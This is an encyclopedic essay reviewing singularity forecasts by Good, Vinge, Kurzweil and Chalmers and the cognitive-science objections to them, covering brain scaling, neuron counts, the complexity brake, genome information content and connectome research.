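# Cognitive-science objections to the technological singularity

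## What singularity forecasts claim about minds

The technological singularity is the forecast that machines will exceed human intelligence and then improve so quickly that the world changes beyond what people can now predict. Most versions attribute the change to an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in machine intelligence caused by machines designing better machines. The forecast depends on assumptions about what intelligence is, where it comes from and how far it can go. These are questions for cognitive science, the joint study of the mind by psychology, neuroscience, linguistics, philosophy, anthropology and computer science.

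### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The argument goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He also thought it fairly likely that anyone who could build a machine of ordinary human ability could build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost.

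Good thought that designers of the first ultraintelligent machine would need to understand more about the brain, human thought, or both, and much of his paper concerns how groups of neurons might store and recall meanings. He expected the machine to contain a vast artificial neural network that learned from reward and punishment, much as a child does. His account of later machines doesn't rely on the brain, because ultraintelligent machines would design them all, on principles he declined to guess at.

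Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its present name. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He described four routes: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He based his dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, but said they would not hold if a single neuron computes far more than most researchers believed, as a minority suspected. In that case, the hardware of the time might fall short of the brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude, and the singularity might never happen.

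In *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) predicted that the singularity would come in 2045, and that the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all the human intelligence of his own day. He based the date on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. As Fisher and Severini (2025) explain in *Making AI Inevitable*, Kurzweil accepts that any one technology grows fast for a while and then levels off, but holds that each technology builds on the last, so the whole succession keeps growing exponentially. AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts about AI, has reconstructed his calculation. He projected that a thousand dollars would buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second in the early 2030s and 10²⁶ by the mid-2040s, and he appears to have combined that curve with a guess at how much computation it would take to disrupt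 human society. He kept the date in his sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, the NZ Herald reported on the book's release.

Good's argument and Kurzweil's date are different kinds of claim. Good argued that if a machine outdoes people at designing machines, it will cause a runaway increase in machine intelligence. His timing was wrong, since the twentieth century ended without an ultraintelligent machine, but that does not refute the conditional. Kurzweil got his date by extending a trend in computing, which could continue to 2045 without any machine ever designing its successor. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, made much the same distinction in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He separated the "intelligence explosion" school from the "accelerating change" school, whose stronger version holds that technology follows smooth and predictable curves.

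### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's reasoning into explicit premises, so that doubters would have to say which one they reject. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is his label for superintelligence, which he puts at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. (Other writers use "superintelligence" more loosely, for a system far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.) The argument then runs:

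1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Every line of Chalmers's argument for a singularity is qualified by "absent defeaters", meaning provided that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. The argument also allows generous timescales, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades. Chalmers said in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

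Chalmers offers two arguments that AI will arrive. The first relies on whole brain emulation, which means running a copy of a particular brain as software. It holds that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that the emulation would behave intelligently. The second holds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it much faster. Chalmers later gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role in *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to critics, because evolution may have needed more complexity, or more luck, than engineers can reproduce.

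The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people reach AI. They need what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that can easily be improved to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction already produces human-level intelligence, but doing it better does not produce geniuses. Brain emulation has a similar weakness, because a more exact copy of a brain is still only a copy of that brain. Chalmers finds machine learning more promising because he expects that researchers could soon improve a learning algorithm that had reached the human level.

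The last step comes from Good. Suppose a designer, AI₀, creates the first system above the human level, AI₁, and call the gap in intelligence between them δ. If AI₁ can create an AI₂ more intelligent than itself by at least δ, and each later system can do the same, the chain eventually reaches superintelligence. If δ is treated as a ratio, a steady gain of 10 per cent gives a hundredfold increase in 49 generations. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself or builds a better successor, which does the same. The loop can also involve hardware. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes feedback through AI software, chip technology and chip production, which has the longest delays because it requires new factories.

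The chain depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the assumption that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. This need not be true. If a 10 per cent gain allows only a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, intelligence levels off about a fifth above its starting point. The computer scientist Drew McDermott pressed this objection. Chalmers answered that his definitions already fix a minimum step of δ, so shrinking steps do not affect the formal argument. That is correct, but the same difficulty then applies to the premise that every system can produce a successor better by δ. Chalmers accepts that this premise is open to question, and concedes that the prospects for a full singularity may depend largely on the proportionality thesis and on what he calls the structure of intelligence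 space.

Chalmers's positive evidence for the thesis is thin. He observes that small differences in design ability among people can produce large differences in what they design. Turing designed a computer, for example, and an average person designs nothing comparable. But Turing's computer was not a better designer than Turing, and it did not design a better computer. The example supports large returns to intelligence in general, while the thesis is about returns in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers also reports a parody suggested by a teacher in one of his audiences. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a "superteacher" could train even better teachers, and a teaching explosion should follow, though hardly anyone expects one. A defender of Good can reply that pupils' brains have fixed capacities and machines do not. That may well be right, but it needs its own support.

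Chalmers has a second version of the argument that doesn't rely on a single quantity called intelligence. It needs only some capacity G, such as programming skill, that amplifies itself. G(x) is the amount of G that a system x has, and G′(x) is the highest level of G that x could build into another system. G amplifies itself if two conditions hold. First, people must be able to create a system with more G than they have. Second, whenever one system in the line of successors has more G than another, its G′ must be greater by at least the same ratio, which is a narrower form of the proportionality thesis. The result matters only if a large enough rise in G always produces a given rise in some other capacity H that people care about, such as skill at science.

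Chalmers derives from this version a list of what could block an explosion. Structural obstacles would mean that no interesting capacity amplifies itself. Human intelligence may already be near a ceiling, people may be unable to create anything smarter than themselves, or returns may diminish, which he considers perhaps the most serious of these possibilities. Correlation obstacles would allow only a narrow explosion, in which machines might keep getting better at programming but not at solving scientific or social problems. Manifestation obstacles would leave the capacity unused, whether because of war, accidents, a shortage of resources, or a decision by people or machines not to build the next system or to prevent others from building it. Chalmers considers lack of motivation and deliberate prevention the most likely of all the obstacles. The objections from cognitive science mostly concern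 structural and correlation obstacles, or doubt that people will reach human-level AI at all.

### Three separate claims

Much of the dispute conflates three claims: that machines can exceed humans, that they will do so soon, and that their improvement will feed on itself. People accept these claims in different combinations. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh predicts superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but argues against runaway improvement, because we might have to program much of it "painfully ourselves". Chalmers, writing in 2010, took an intelligence explosion seriously but doubted that even human-level AI was close.

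In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach human-level intelligence. He disputes only the claim that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate for long enough to cause a break in human history.

An objection can therefore refute one claim without refuting the others. Igor Aleksander, another AI researcher, argued from the state of existing systems that human-level AI was far off. Chalmers replied that this casts doubt on forecasts of years, perhaps decades, but does little against a forecast of centuries. Similarly, proof that machines can exceed humans would not show that they will improve themselves without end, though a machine that surpassed people and then levelled off could still change a great deal. Even a good case for any of the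 three claims does not make the outcome certain. Fisher and Severini distinguish writers such as Vinge, who treated the transformation as inevitable, from those who call it only likely. The claim that it is inevitable needs a much stronger argument.

### What the forecast assumes about minds

All three claims rest on premises about minds. One is that people can build a mind in the time the forecast allows. Aleksander thought this would require complete self-knowledge and a finished cognitive psychology, whereas Chalmers expects that brute-force emulation, artificial evolution or machine learning could succeed without either. The objection to this premise is that the brain is too complex to understand in time, and that understanding it gets harder as knowledge grows. Mark Greaves and the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen called this growing difficulty the complexity brake.

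The forecast also assumes that intelligence is a quantity that can be raised and used to rank systems. Even friendly accounts have trouble defining this quantity. Walsh points out that exponential growth on one measure of intelligence is linear growth on a logarithmic one, and Chalmers agrees that his argument needs a measure close to the intuitive one. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), who defend the forecast, try to avoid human yardsticks by defining intelligence as an agent's capacity to achieve its preferences efficiently across many domains. Faster hardware alone may not increase intelligence. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed for a thousand subjective years, would reach any human insight. Critics of this premise hold that intelligence is a collection of partly separate abilities, with no single quantity to raise.

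Singularity forecasts also assume that intelligence resides in the machine, since redesigning a machine makes it more intelligent only to the extent that this is true. Among the commentators on Chalmers's paper, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen stressed the body's role in human intelligence, and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn stressed culture's role. Chalmers answered briefly that designers can build in both. One objection to the premise is that a mind needs a body and a setting in which to act. Another is that most of what looks like individual human intelligence is knowledge that cultures have accumulated over generations.

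Finally, a singularity requires each gain in intelligence to make the next one easier, or at least no harder. Walsh thinks proponents confuse the intelligence needed to do a task with the ability to improve that intelligence. People get better at a particular task much more easily than they get better at learning in general, and he sees no reason why machines would be different. The objection from cognitive science is that thinking is computation and has computational limits, so the remaining problems may get harder faster than intelligence grows.

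## The case that intelligence can rise far above the human level

Even if machines reach human-level intelligence, they might level off soon afterwards. Chalmers listed such a ceiling among the obstacles to an intelligence explosion. Those who expect an explosion answer that human brains work within limits of size, energy and speed that machines do not share, and that a modest change from ape brains to human brains brought an enormous gain in ability.

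### Limits that machines do not share

A human brain weighs about 1.5 kilograms, and a much larger one would make childbirth more dangerous, whereas a computer can fill a building. In her chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel estimates that brains use 6 kilocalories a day for every billion neurons. For the 86 billion neurons of an average human brain, that comes to 516 kilocalories a day, or 25 watts, slightly above the usual round figure of 20. A single current AI chip can draw a thousand watts or more, and developers link many thousands of them. The brain is much more efficient, but a computer's owners can keep adding power, while a body has to get its energy from food.

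Wiring also constrains larger brains. Herculano-Houzel reports that as the cerebral cortex of primates (the brain's folded outer layer) gains neurons, a smaller share of them send fibres to distant regions. A cortex with ten times as many neurons has only about seven times as many long-range connections. Even the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at only roughly 120 metres a second, while light in an optical fibre travels at about 200,000 kilometres a second. In a hundredth of a second, the nerve signal covers little more than a metre and the light covers 2,000 kilometres, so a machine can be far larger than a brain and still exchange signals quickly between its parts.

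Neurons fire only about a hundred times a second, so anything a person does in about a second, such as recognising a face, can involve at most a hundred or so steps that depend on one another, even if billions of neurons work in parallel at each step. Neuroscientists call this the hundred-step rule, and Yudkowsky (2013) draws on it in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. An ordinary processor of 2013 could perform about 10¹⁴ steps in sequence in a day, roughly ten million times as many as a neuron. A conversation with one remark every five seconds for 150,000 years would contain about 10¹² remarks, a hundredth of that processor's daily total. The comparison still roughly holds, because chipmakers have mostly added parallel units since 2013 and processors have gained little sequential speed.

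The ratio does not mean that a machine would think ten million times faster than a person. Yudkowsky acknowledged that one step in a processor may be only a single multiplication, and that a thought might need a vast number of them. He could not rule out that the first human-level system would think slowly even while using much of the available hardware, though he thought such a system would have more to gain from better algorithms.

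People also can't copy what they know. Every child starts from scratch, but a trained program can be duplicated in the time it takes to copy a file. Yudkowsky makes the point about children in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), which answers an AI researcher who had called such an explosion impossible.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

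In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three possible forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. If it ran a million times faster, it would do a year of thinking in about half a minute. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance, across many general fields, far exceeds that of any existing system. Companies and scientific communities are weak examples. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, and could have thoughts that people can't, much as people have thoughts that chimpanzees can't.

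For a given amount of computing power, Yudkowsky expects extra minds to bring the smallest gain, larger or faster minds a bigger one, and better-designed minds the biggest. One reason is that a fast processor can imitate several slow ones working side by side, but the reverse isn't always possible. Another is that no number of chimpanzees could match a human's intellectual work. He also cites a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of opponents, who coordinated their moves in an online forum with guidance from four chess masters. One game against mostly weaker players is slight evidence, and Yudkowsky describes his ranking as informal. The ranking also reflects how poorly people pool their thoughts through speech. Copies of a program could exchange information much faster, so the ranking may undervalue collective superintelligence in machines.

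Walsh disputes the argument from speed by adapting Vinge's example of the fast-thinking dog. He says such a dog would still be unlikely to play chess. Human intelligence also depends on years of experience and training, and he sees no clear reason to think that faster processing could replace them. He quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who says that processing power is not "pixie dust" that solves every problem.

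Yudkowsky concedes much of this, writing that sped-up humans would not be superintelligences and that the planet's dominant species isn't the one with the fastest neurons. But the forecast concerns a mind that can already do research, which a dog can't do at any speed. Bostrom's definition likewise requires a speed superintelligence to be able to do everything a human mind can do. Yudkowsky argues that the twenty-first century differs from the eleventh mostly because people had time to make discoveries that depended on earlier ones. A faster mind could work through such a series of discoveries sooner.

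How much sooner a faster mind gets results depends on what else it has to wait for. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but can't run new experiments in physics or biology. He guesses that AI research might advance only fifty times faster, because the researchers would still have to wait for their computers. The figure is only an illustration, but by allowing for this delay Yudkowsky concedes part of Walsh's point about experience. Speed can't give a mind an ability it lacks, and the outside world limits how quickly even an able mind can learn. Within those limits, a human-level machine could still gain a great deal from speed.

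### What the growth of hominid brains implies

The second argument starts from evolution. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and humans can do vastly more. Yudkowsky attributes most of this difference in ability to better algorithms, meaning improvements in how the brain processes information, rather than to brain size. He argues that if a fourfold enlargement of the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early human relative, had been enough to produce a human, humans would have evolved much sooner, because selection can change the size of an organ quickly.

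Yudkowsky also infers, more indirectly, from the growth of hominid brains that better algorithms made additional brain tissue more valuable. A body has limited energy to divide among its organs. If a little more energy for the brain improved an animal's chances of leaving descendants by more than the same energy spent on the immune system, selection would shift energy to the brain until the two returns were about equal. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19 per cent of the body's energy instead of 20. If extra thinking brought little benefit, or extra neurons added little thinking, selection would then favour a smaller brain that used less energy. Hominid brains grew instead. Economists call a similar effect the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient lamps can lead people to spend more on lighting in total because each unit of light costs less.

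Yudkowsky's inference can be put in symbols. Let *F*(*A*, *B*) be the benefit, in reproductive success, of a brain of size *B* that runs algorithms of quality *A*, and let *c* be the reproductive success lost to each extra unit of brain. Under selection, brain size settles near the value at which the marginal benefit, ∂*F*/∂*B*, equals *c*. If *c* stays the same and brains grow as *A* improves, the better algorithms must have raised ∂*F*/∂*B*. But brains would also grow if *c* fell, even if *F* and *A* did not change. The inference therefore requires that a fall in *c* does not by itself explain the growth.

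He acknowledges that the argument provides almost no information about how much intelligence a larger brain would produce with unchanged algorithms. It also combines two separate returns, the gain in thinking from a larger brain and the gain in reproduction from better thinking, which need not go together. The mathematician John von Neumann, his standard example of extreme intelligence, had only one child. Difficult births could explain why no one has a brain three times the normal size. But some people with larger heads than average are born without harming their mothers, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, so he concludes that selection for larger brains has not been strong in the recent past.

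His firmest conclusion is that human intelligence did not require an exponential increase in hardware, since brains grew fourfold rather than a hundredfold. This counts against any theory in which each equal gain in intelligence always requires multiplying the previous hardware.

### A scaled-up primate brain

Brain size is a crude measure of hardware, because brains of equal weight can contain very different numbers of neurons. Herculano-Houzel's laboratory developed a quick way to count them. As she explains to Muehlhauser in *Suzana Herculano-Houzel on cognitive ability and brain size* (2014), researchers dissolve preserved brain tissue into a liquid, stain the cell nuclei and count them under a microscope. Each cell has exactly one nucleus, so the number of nuclei equals the number of cells.

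Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, compares the results across groups of mammals. In rodents, neurons get larger as their number increases, so a brain with ten times the neurons weighs about 35 times as much. In primates, it weighs only about 11 times as much. A rodent with as many neurons as a human would need a 35-kilogram brain. The table compares her figures for the human brain with the predictions of the primate and rodent rules, and adds later counts for the African elephant.

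| Brain | Weight | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, measured | 1.5 kg | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Primate of human brain size, predicted | 1.5 kg | 93 billion | 25 billion |
| Rodent of human brain size, predicted | 1.5 kg | 12 billion | 2 billion |
| African elephant, measured | 4–5 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |

She concludes that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, remarkable for how many neurons it has but not for how it packs them. She estimates that chimpanzees have 28 billion neurons and gorillas 33 billion. The human total is close to the prediction for a primate, though the cortex has about a third fewer neurons than predicted. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that the evidence can't justify a single figure for the human total and puts the range of estimates at 61 to 99 billion. Even 61 billion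 is nearly twice the estimate for a gorilla.

Proponents can argue that evolution kept the primate design, roughly tripled the number of neurons and produced a species that could reach the Moon, so machines could go further in the same direction. Herculano-Houzel offers some support, suggesting that because neurons work in combination, ability may rise exponentially with their number, perhaps with sudden jumps at certain thresholds. But she has no scale for measuring ability across species, and the argument depends heavily on this speculation. By her own figures, gorillas have about three times as many neurons as baboons, and humans about three times as many as gorillas. If number were all that mattered, proponents would have to explain why the second tripling achieved so much more than the first.

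Herculano-Houzel has already had to revise her theory because of the elephant count. She had predicted that elephants would have fewer neurons than humans. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, found three times as many, with 97.5 per cent of them in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. She now thinks the number of neurons in the cortex is the limiting factor. The revised theory fits the elephant, but the elephant can't be used to test it because she made the revision after seeing the count.

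Differences among people give another reason for doubt. According to *The uniqueness of the human brain*, three studies of cortical neurons each found variation of 100 per cent or more between individuals. Some of that may be measurement error, but twofold differences between people evidently don't produce a gap like the one between humans and apes. Herculano-Houzel warns against applying the cross-species pattern to individuals.

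Neuron counts can't show how much of the gap comes from number and how much from organisation, because two brains with equal counts may be wired very differently. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* notes that the anatomy and development of the human brain diverged from those of other primates in several key ways. Herculano-Houzel sees no conflict between such changes and her findings, which concern how many neurons fit into a given mass of tissue. The counts are therefore consistent with Yudkowsky's view that algorithms made most of the difference, but they do not confirm it.

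Her work on energy is a bigger problem for his argument, because it offers another explanation for why brains grew. She and a colleague estimated from fossil skulls that *Australopithecus* and its close relatives had about 27 to 35 billion neurons, *Homo erectus* 62 billion, and later human species 76 to 90 billion. An extra 60 billion neurons need 360 more kilocalories a day, which great apes probably can't get from raw food in the hours they have for feeding. She proposes that cooking allowed brains to grow, because cooked food yields more energy and takes less time to eat. In the notation above, cooking lowered *c*, so brains could have grown without any rise in the returns on brain size.

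Her proposal is contested. *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* rejects it in its title and finds little agreement on what caused the growth. *Oxygen and the Spark of Human Brain Evolution* describes several cycles that reinforced one another, some within the individual and others across generations. On that account, brains may have grown both because energy became easier to get and because thinking brought greater returns. Until researchers can separate the two causes, the growth of hominid brains is weak evidence that returns were rising. But the energy explanation also helps proponents in one way. If food supply kept brains small, more neurons would still have been useful, and a machine with its own power station would not face that limit.

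The gap between humans and apes might also come from a gain that can happen only once. Yudkowsky thinks it unlikely that humans have crossed a threshold of generality beyond which a mind can understand anything that can be understood, since many people try to learn linear algebra and fail. With unlimited time and paper, such a person could carry out by hand every step of a program that simulated von Neumann and still not understand linear algebra, so being able to execute any computation doesn't make a mind suited to every subject. He also thinks it unlikely that a species as young as ours has already crossed every important threshold, when people can't rewrite their own mental machinery or follow long chains of reasoning without error. These are good reasons to expect room above the human level, but we can't use them to estimate how much a machine would gain from it.

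### The chimpanzee test

Yudkowsky routinely asks people who argue that intelligence far above the human level is impossible why the same argument doesn't prove that humans can't far outdo chimpanzees. He puts this question repeatedly to François Chollet in his MIRI reply. Chollet had argued, for instance, that a brain with smarter parts would have more trouble coordinating them. Long-range connections thin out in larger primate brains, which suggests that coordination does get harder, but that difficulty did not stop humans from becoming far more capable than chimpanzees.

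Chollet also argued that if high intelligence brought great power over the world, people with exceptionally high IQs would already have it. Yudkowsky answers that, by the same reasoning, the failure of the cleverest chimpanzees to build rockets would show that no human could walk on the Moon. He argues that the range of ability within a species is a poor guide to what other designs can do, and gives a genetic reason. If a new mental ability needed ten genetic components, each carried by half the population, only about one person in a thousand would inherit all ten, too few for selection to favour the combination. Complex abilities therefore spread through a species one component at a time, and everyone, even von Neumann, ends up with nearly the same brain design. Yudkowsky also cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself to play Go far better than any person.

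If an objection says that some feature of minds prevents large gains in ability, and chimpanzees have that feature too, then humans are a counterexample, which shows that the feature is not enough to prevent such gains. This test refutes many claims of impossibility, including those based only on the observation that every mind depends on its surroundings. It does not rule out an obstacle that first appears at or above the human level, such as a ceiling just beyond our own abilities. It also assumes that the difference between humans and chimpanzees lies mainly in individual brains. Those who attribute most of the difference to human culture reject this assumption.

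The test also doesn't show that intelligence can rise quickly, since evolution took about five million years to get from early hominids to modern humans. Someone who thinks that researchers will need centuries to understand intelligence, or that each improvement will require long experiments, can agree that humans far surpass chimpanzees. So can Walsh, who expects superhuman machines but no runaway improvement. Yudkowsky warns Chollet that even if a mind needs some experience to master a new problem, it does not necessarily need enough to slow it down much. Similarly, his own example shows that a large gain is possible, but not how quickly it can happen.

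## The objection that the brain is too complex to understand in time

Larger, faster machines can outthink people only if they have the right software. In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), an essay for MIT Technology Review, Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that such software is unlikely to exist by 2045, Kurzweil's date for the singularity. They thought building it would require a deep science of human cognition, which the complexity brake would slow.

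### The complexity brake

Allen and Greaves claimed that a singularity would be a very long time coming, not that it is impossible. They thought faster hardware would not be enough without better programs. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* identifies three routes to such programs in Allen and Greaves' essay: a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, and building something equivalent from scratch.

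The complexity brake is Allen and Greaves's main reason for pessimism about the first route. As researchers look deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. A computer's memory consists of billions of identical transistors, but evolution and the environment have refined each circuit in the brain individually, so researchers keep finding more variation as they look closer. The economist Arnold Kling, in *The Complexity Brake*, quotes their conclusion that understanding the brain's structure is "getting harder as we learn more", and suspects the same of cancer and macroeconomics. *Existential risk from AI*, an online collection of arguments, reproduces passages in which Allen and Greaves also describe discovery as irregular, because major conceptual breakthroughs don't arrive when predicted and new paradigms sometimes force scientists to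 reopen questions they thought they had settled.

They were no more hopeful about duplicating brains. They pointed out that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy isn't enough to simulate its flight, because the programmer also needs to know how the parts work together. In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Lincoln Cannon (2011) replied that scanning lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand. He is right that copying a brain doesn't require a theory of thought, but it does require knowing how each kind of part behaves, which was the point of the bird example.

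Christof Koch, then chief scientific officer of the brain institute that Allen had founded, quantified a similar worry. The chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar explains the calculation in Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain*. Koch counted the ways of dividing a system's components into groups that might interact. Three components can be divided in 5 ways, and ten in 115,975. He estimated that working through all the possibilities for the 2 million neurons of a visual cortex would take about 10 million years, even if computers kept improving at their historical pace.

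That estimate assumes that researchers must examine every possibility. Engineers understand computer chips without doing so, because chips consist of modules and only the connections between modules need separate study. If a visual cortex consisted of ten modules, researchers would have only Koch's 115,975 possibilities to examine at that level. Koch suggests modules as a way around the problem. Jogalekar thinks studying modules is more feasible than tracing every interaction, but warns that nobody knows how to define the brain's modules, which may change from moment to moment.

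The brake also matters less over long periods. In *If we already understood the brain, would we even know it?*, the psychologist Tal Yarkoni (2018) supposes that understanding the brain requires a thousand times as much knowledge as we have. Knowledge would have to grow by only 3.5 per cent a year to reach that level in 200 years, a rate he finds easy to believe. Reaching it in the 34 years between Allen and Greaves's essay and 2045 would require growth of more than 22 per cent a year. The factor of a thousand is a guess, and Allen and Greaves would deny that knowledge compounds so smoothly. Still, their objection is clearly much stronger against Kurzweil's date than against Chalmers, who allows centuries. AI Impacts makes the related criticism that, without comparable measures of progress in brain science and AI, we can't infer from "slow" and "far to go" that researchers will miss a particular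 date.

### How much design a genome can hold

Kurzweil replied in the same magazine, and *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reproduces much of what he wrote. He compared technology to a gas, whose particles move unpredictably while the gas as a whole follows precise laws. He argued that the overall trend in technology is similarly predictable, even though individual research projects are not. The comparison works best for the price of computing, which is measurable. The biologist PZ Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, had already complained that Kurzweil offered no measure of how much we know about the brain or how much we need to know.

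Kurzweil also replied that the brain's design must be much simpler than the brain itself, because the design has to fit into the genome. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds and takes 2 bits to record, so the total is 6 billion bits, or 750 million bytes, which Kurzweil rounds to 800 million. Much of the genome is repetitive, and one sequence, Alu, appears hundreds of thousands of times. Kurzweil estimated in 2010 that removing the redundancy leaves about 50 million bytes. He assigned half of that to the brain, which gives the 25 million bytes reported in *Kurzweil vs. Myers* (2010), a discussion thread on the website MetaFilter.

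Kurzweil's estimates of the useful information in the whole genome have varied. *One Half an Argument*, his 2001 reply on Edge to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, put it at 23 million bytes. His later *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* gave 30 to 100 million. He describes the reduction as lossless compression, from which the original could be recovered exactly, but it is doubtful that lossless compression could achieve so large a saving. Other evidence supports the order of magnitude. *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* (2014), by Rands and colleagues, estimated how much of our DNA natural selection preserves, and 8.2 per cent of the genome's 750 million bytes is about 60 million.

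A list of the brain's connections would take some 18 million times as much data as Kurzweil's figure for the brain's design. Brain Blogger's *Mapping The Brain* (2015) gives the usual round figures of 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, and warns readers to treat even these with caution. A list arranged neuron by neuron has to record where each connection leads. Identifying one neuron among 100 billion takes 37 bits, so the list needs 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 460 terabytes, without including the strength of any connection.

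The genome therefore cannot list every connection in the brain. Kurzweil concludes that it specifies processes that start with a good deal of randomness, organise themselves, and build the same patterns repeatedly. He estimates that the cortex contains about a billion copies of a pattern-recognising module. If so, evolution cannot have designed each circuit separately. But Allen and Greaves had credited the refinement of circuits to evolution "and environmental factors", and the genome does not limit how much the environment contributes.

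Myers and the neurologist Steven Novella made this their main objection. In the post reprinted as Gizmodo's *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain*, Myers wrote that the genome holds molecular tools and conditional rules for using them, not the brain's design, and that the brain develops from cell interactions, few of which biologists understand. Similarly, a recipe doesn't describe the cake and produces nothing without an oven. Novella argued in Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* that there is no such thing as a brain before it interacts with its environment. The visual cortex needs visual stimulation to develop properly, and the language areas need exposure to spoken language. He and Myers also rejected the inference from repeated modules. Cortical neurons of one type share a general shape, but each has its own connections, and those differences matter.

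Myers went further and denied that the information in a seed limits the complexity of what grows from it. He compared that idea to counting the transistors in an Intel chip and concluding that it takes little information to create every operating system and computer game.

Information theory helps to separate what is right in this from what is wrong. Let *K*(*x*) be the length of the shortest computer program that produces *x*. Then, roughly,

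*K*(adult brain) ≤ *K*(genome) + *K*(machinery) + *K*(experience) + *K*(chance),

where the machinery is the egg cell together with the physics and chemistry that turn genes into tissue. Fixed rules alone can't add information in this sense, however intricate the result looks, so Myers is wrong if he means that development creates information out of nothing. He is right that a brain takes in a great deal from outside the genome, and Kurzweil's figure covers only the first term on the right. The software on an Intel chip comes from outside too, which makes it a good analogy for what a brain learns and a poor one for how a brain starts.

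Kurzweil accepts that learning adds information, but says the same is true of AI systems. Later systems support his claim. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, contains 175 billion numbers learned from text. At two bytes each, they take up 350 gigabytes, while the code needed to define and train such a model is tiny by comparison.

The genome may well limit the size of the brain's starting design, if we leave aside the machinery that reads it, but a small design can still be very hard to find. A file of 25 million bytes, or 200 million bits, has 2 to the power of 200 million possible contents, so a researcher who knows only its length knows almost nothing about which one is right. Even with a complete genome, a programmer would have to simulate the brain's development to grow one in a computer. Kurzweil expected to learn the brain's methods by studying brains, not by growing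 one this way.

### What maps and simulations of brains have achieved

A connectome is a complete map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. To make one, researchers cut preserved tissue into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. Software then follows each fibre from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. Biologists published the wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, in 1986. Nobody has yet turned that map into a simulation that reproduces everything the worm does.

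In 2024 the FlyWire project published the connectome of an adult female fruit fly, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* ("Can a brain be run from the map of its connections?"), a 2026 article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, calls it the first complete map for an animal with even moderately complex behaviour. A year later a team of more than 100 scientists mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, less than 1 per cent of the whole, and recorded the activity of its cells. Francis Crick, who shared a Nobel Prize for the structure of DNA, had dismissed this task in 1979 as "asking for the impossible", according to the science writer Carl Zimmer, quoted by Mind Matters (2025).

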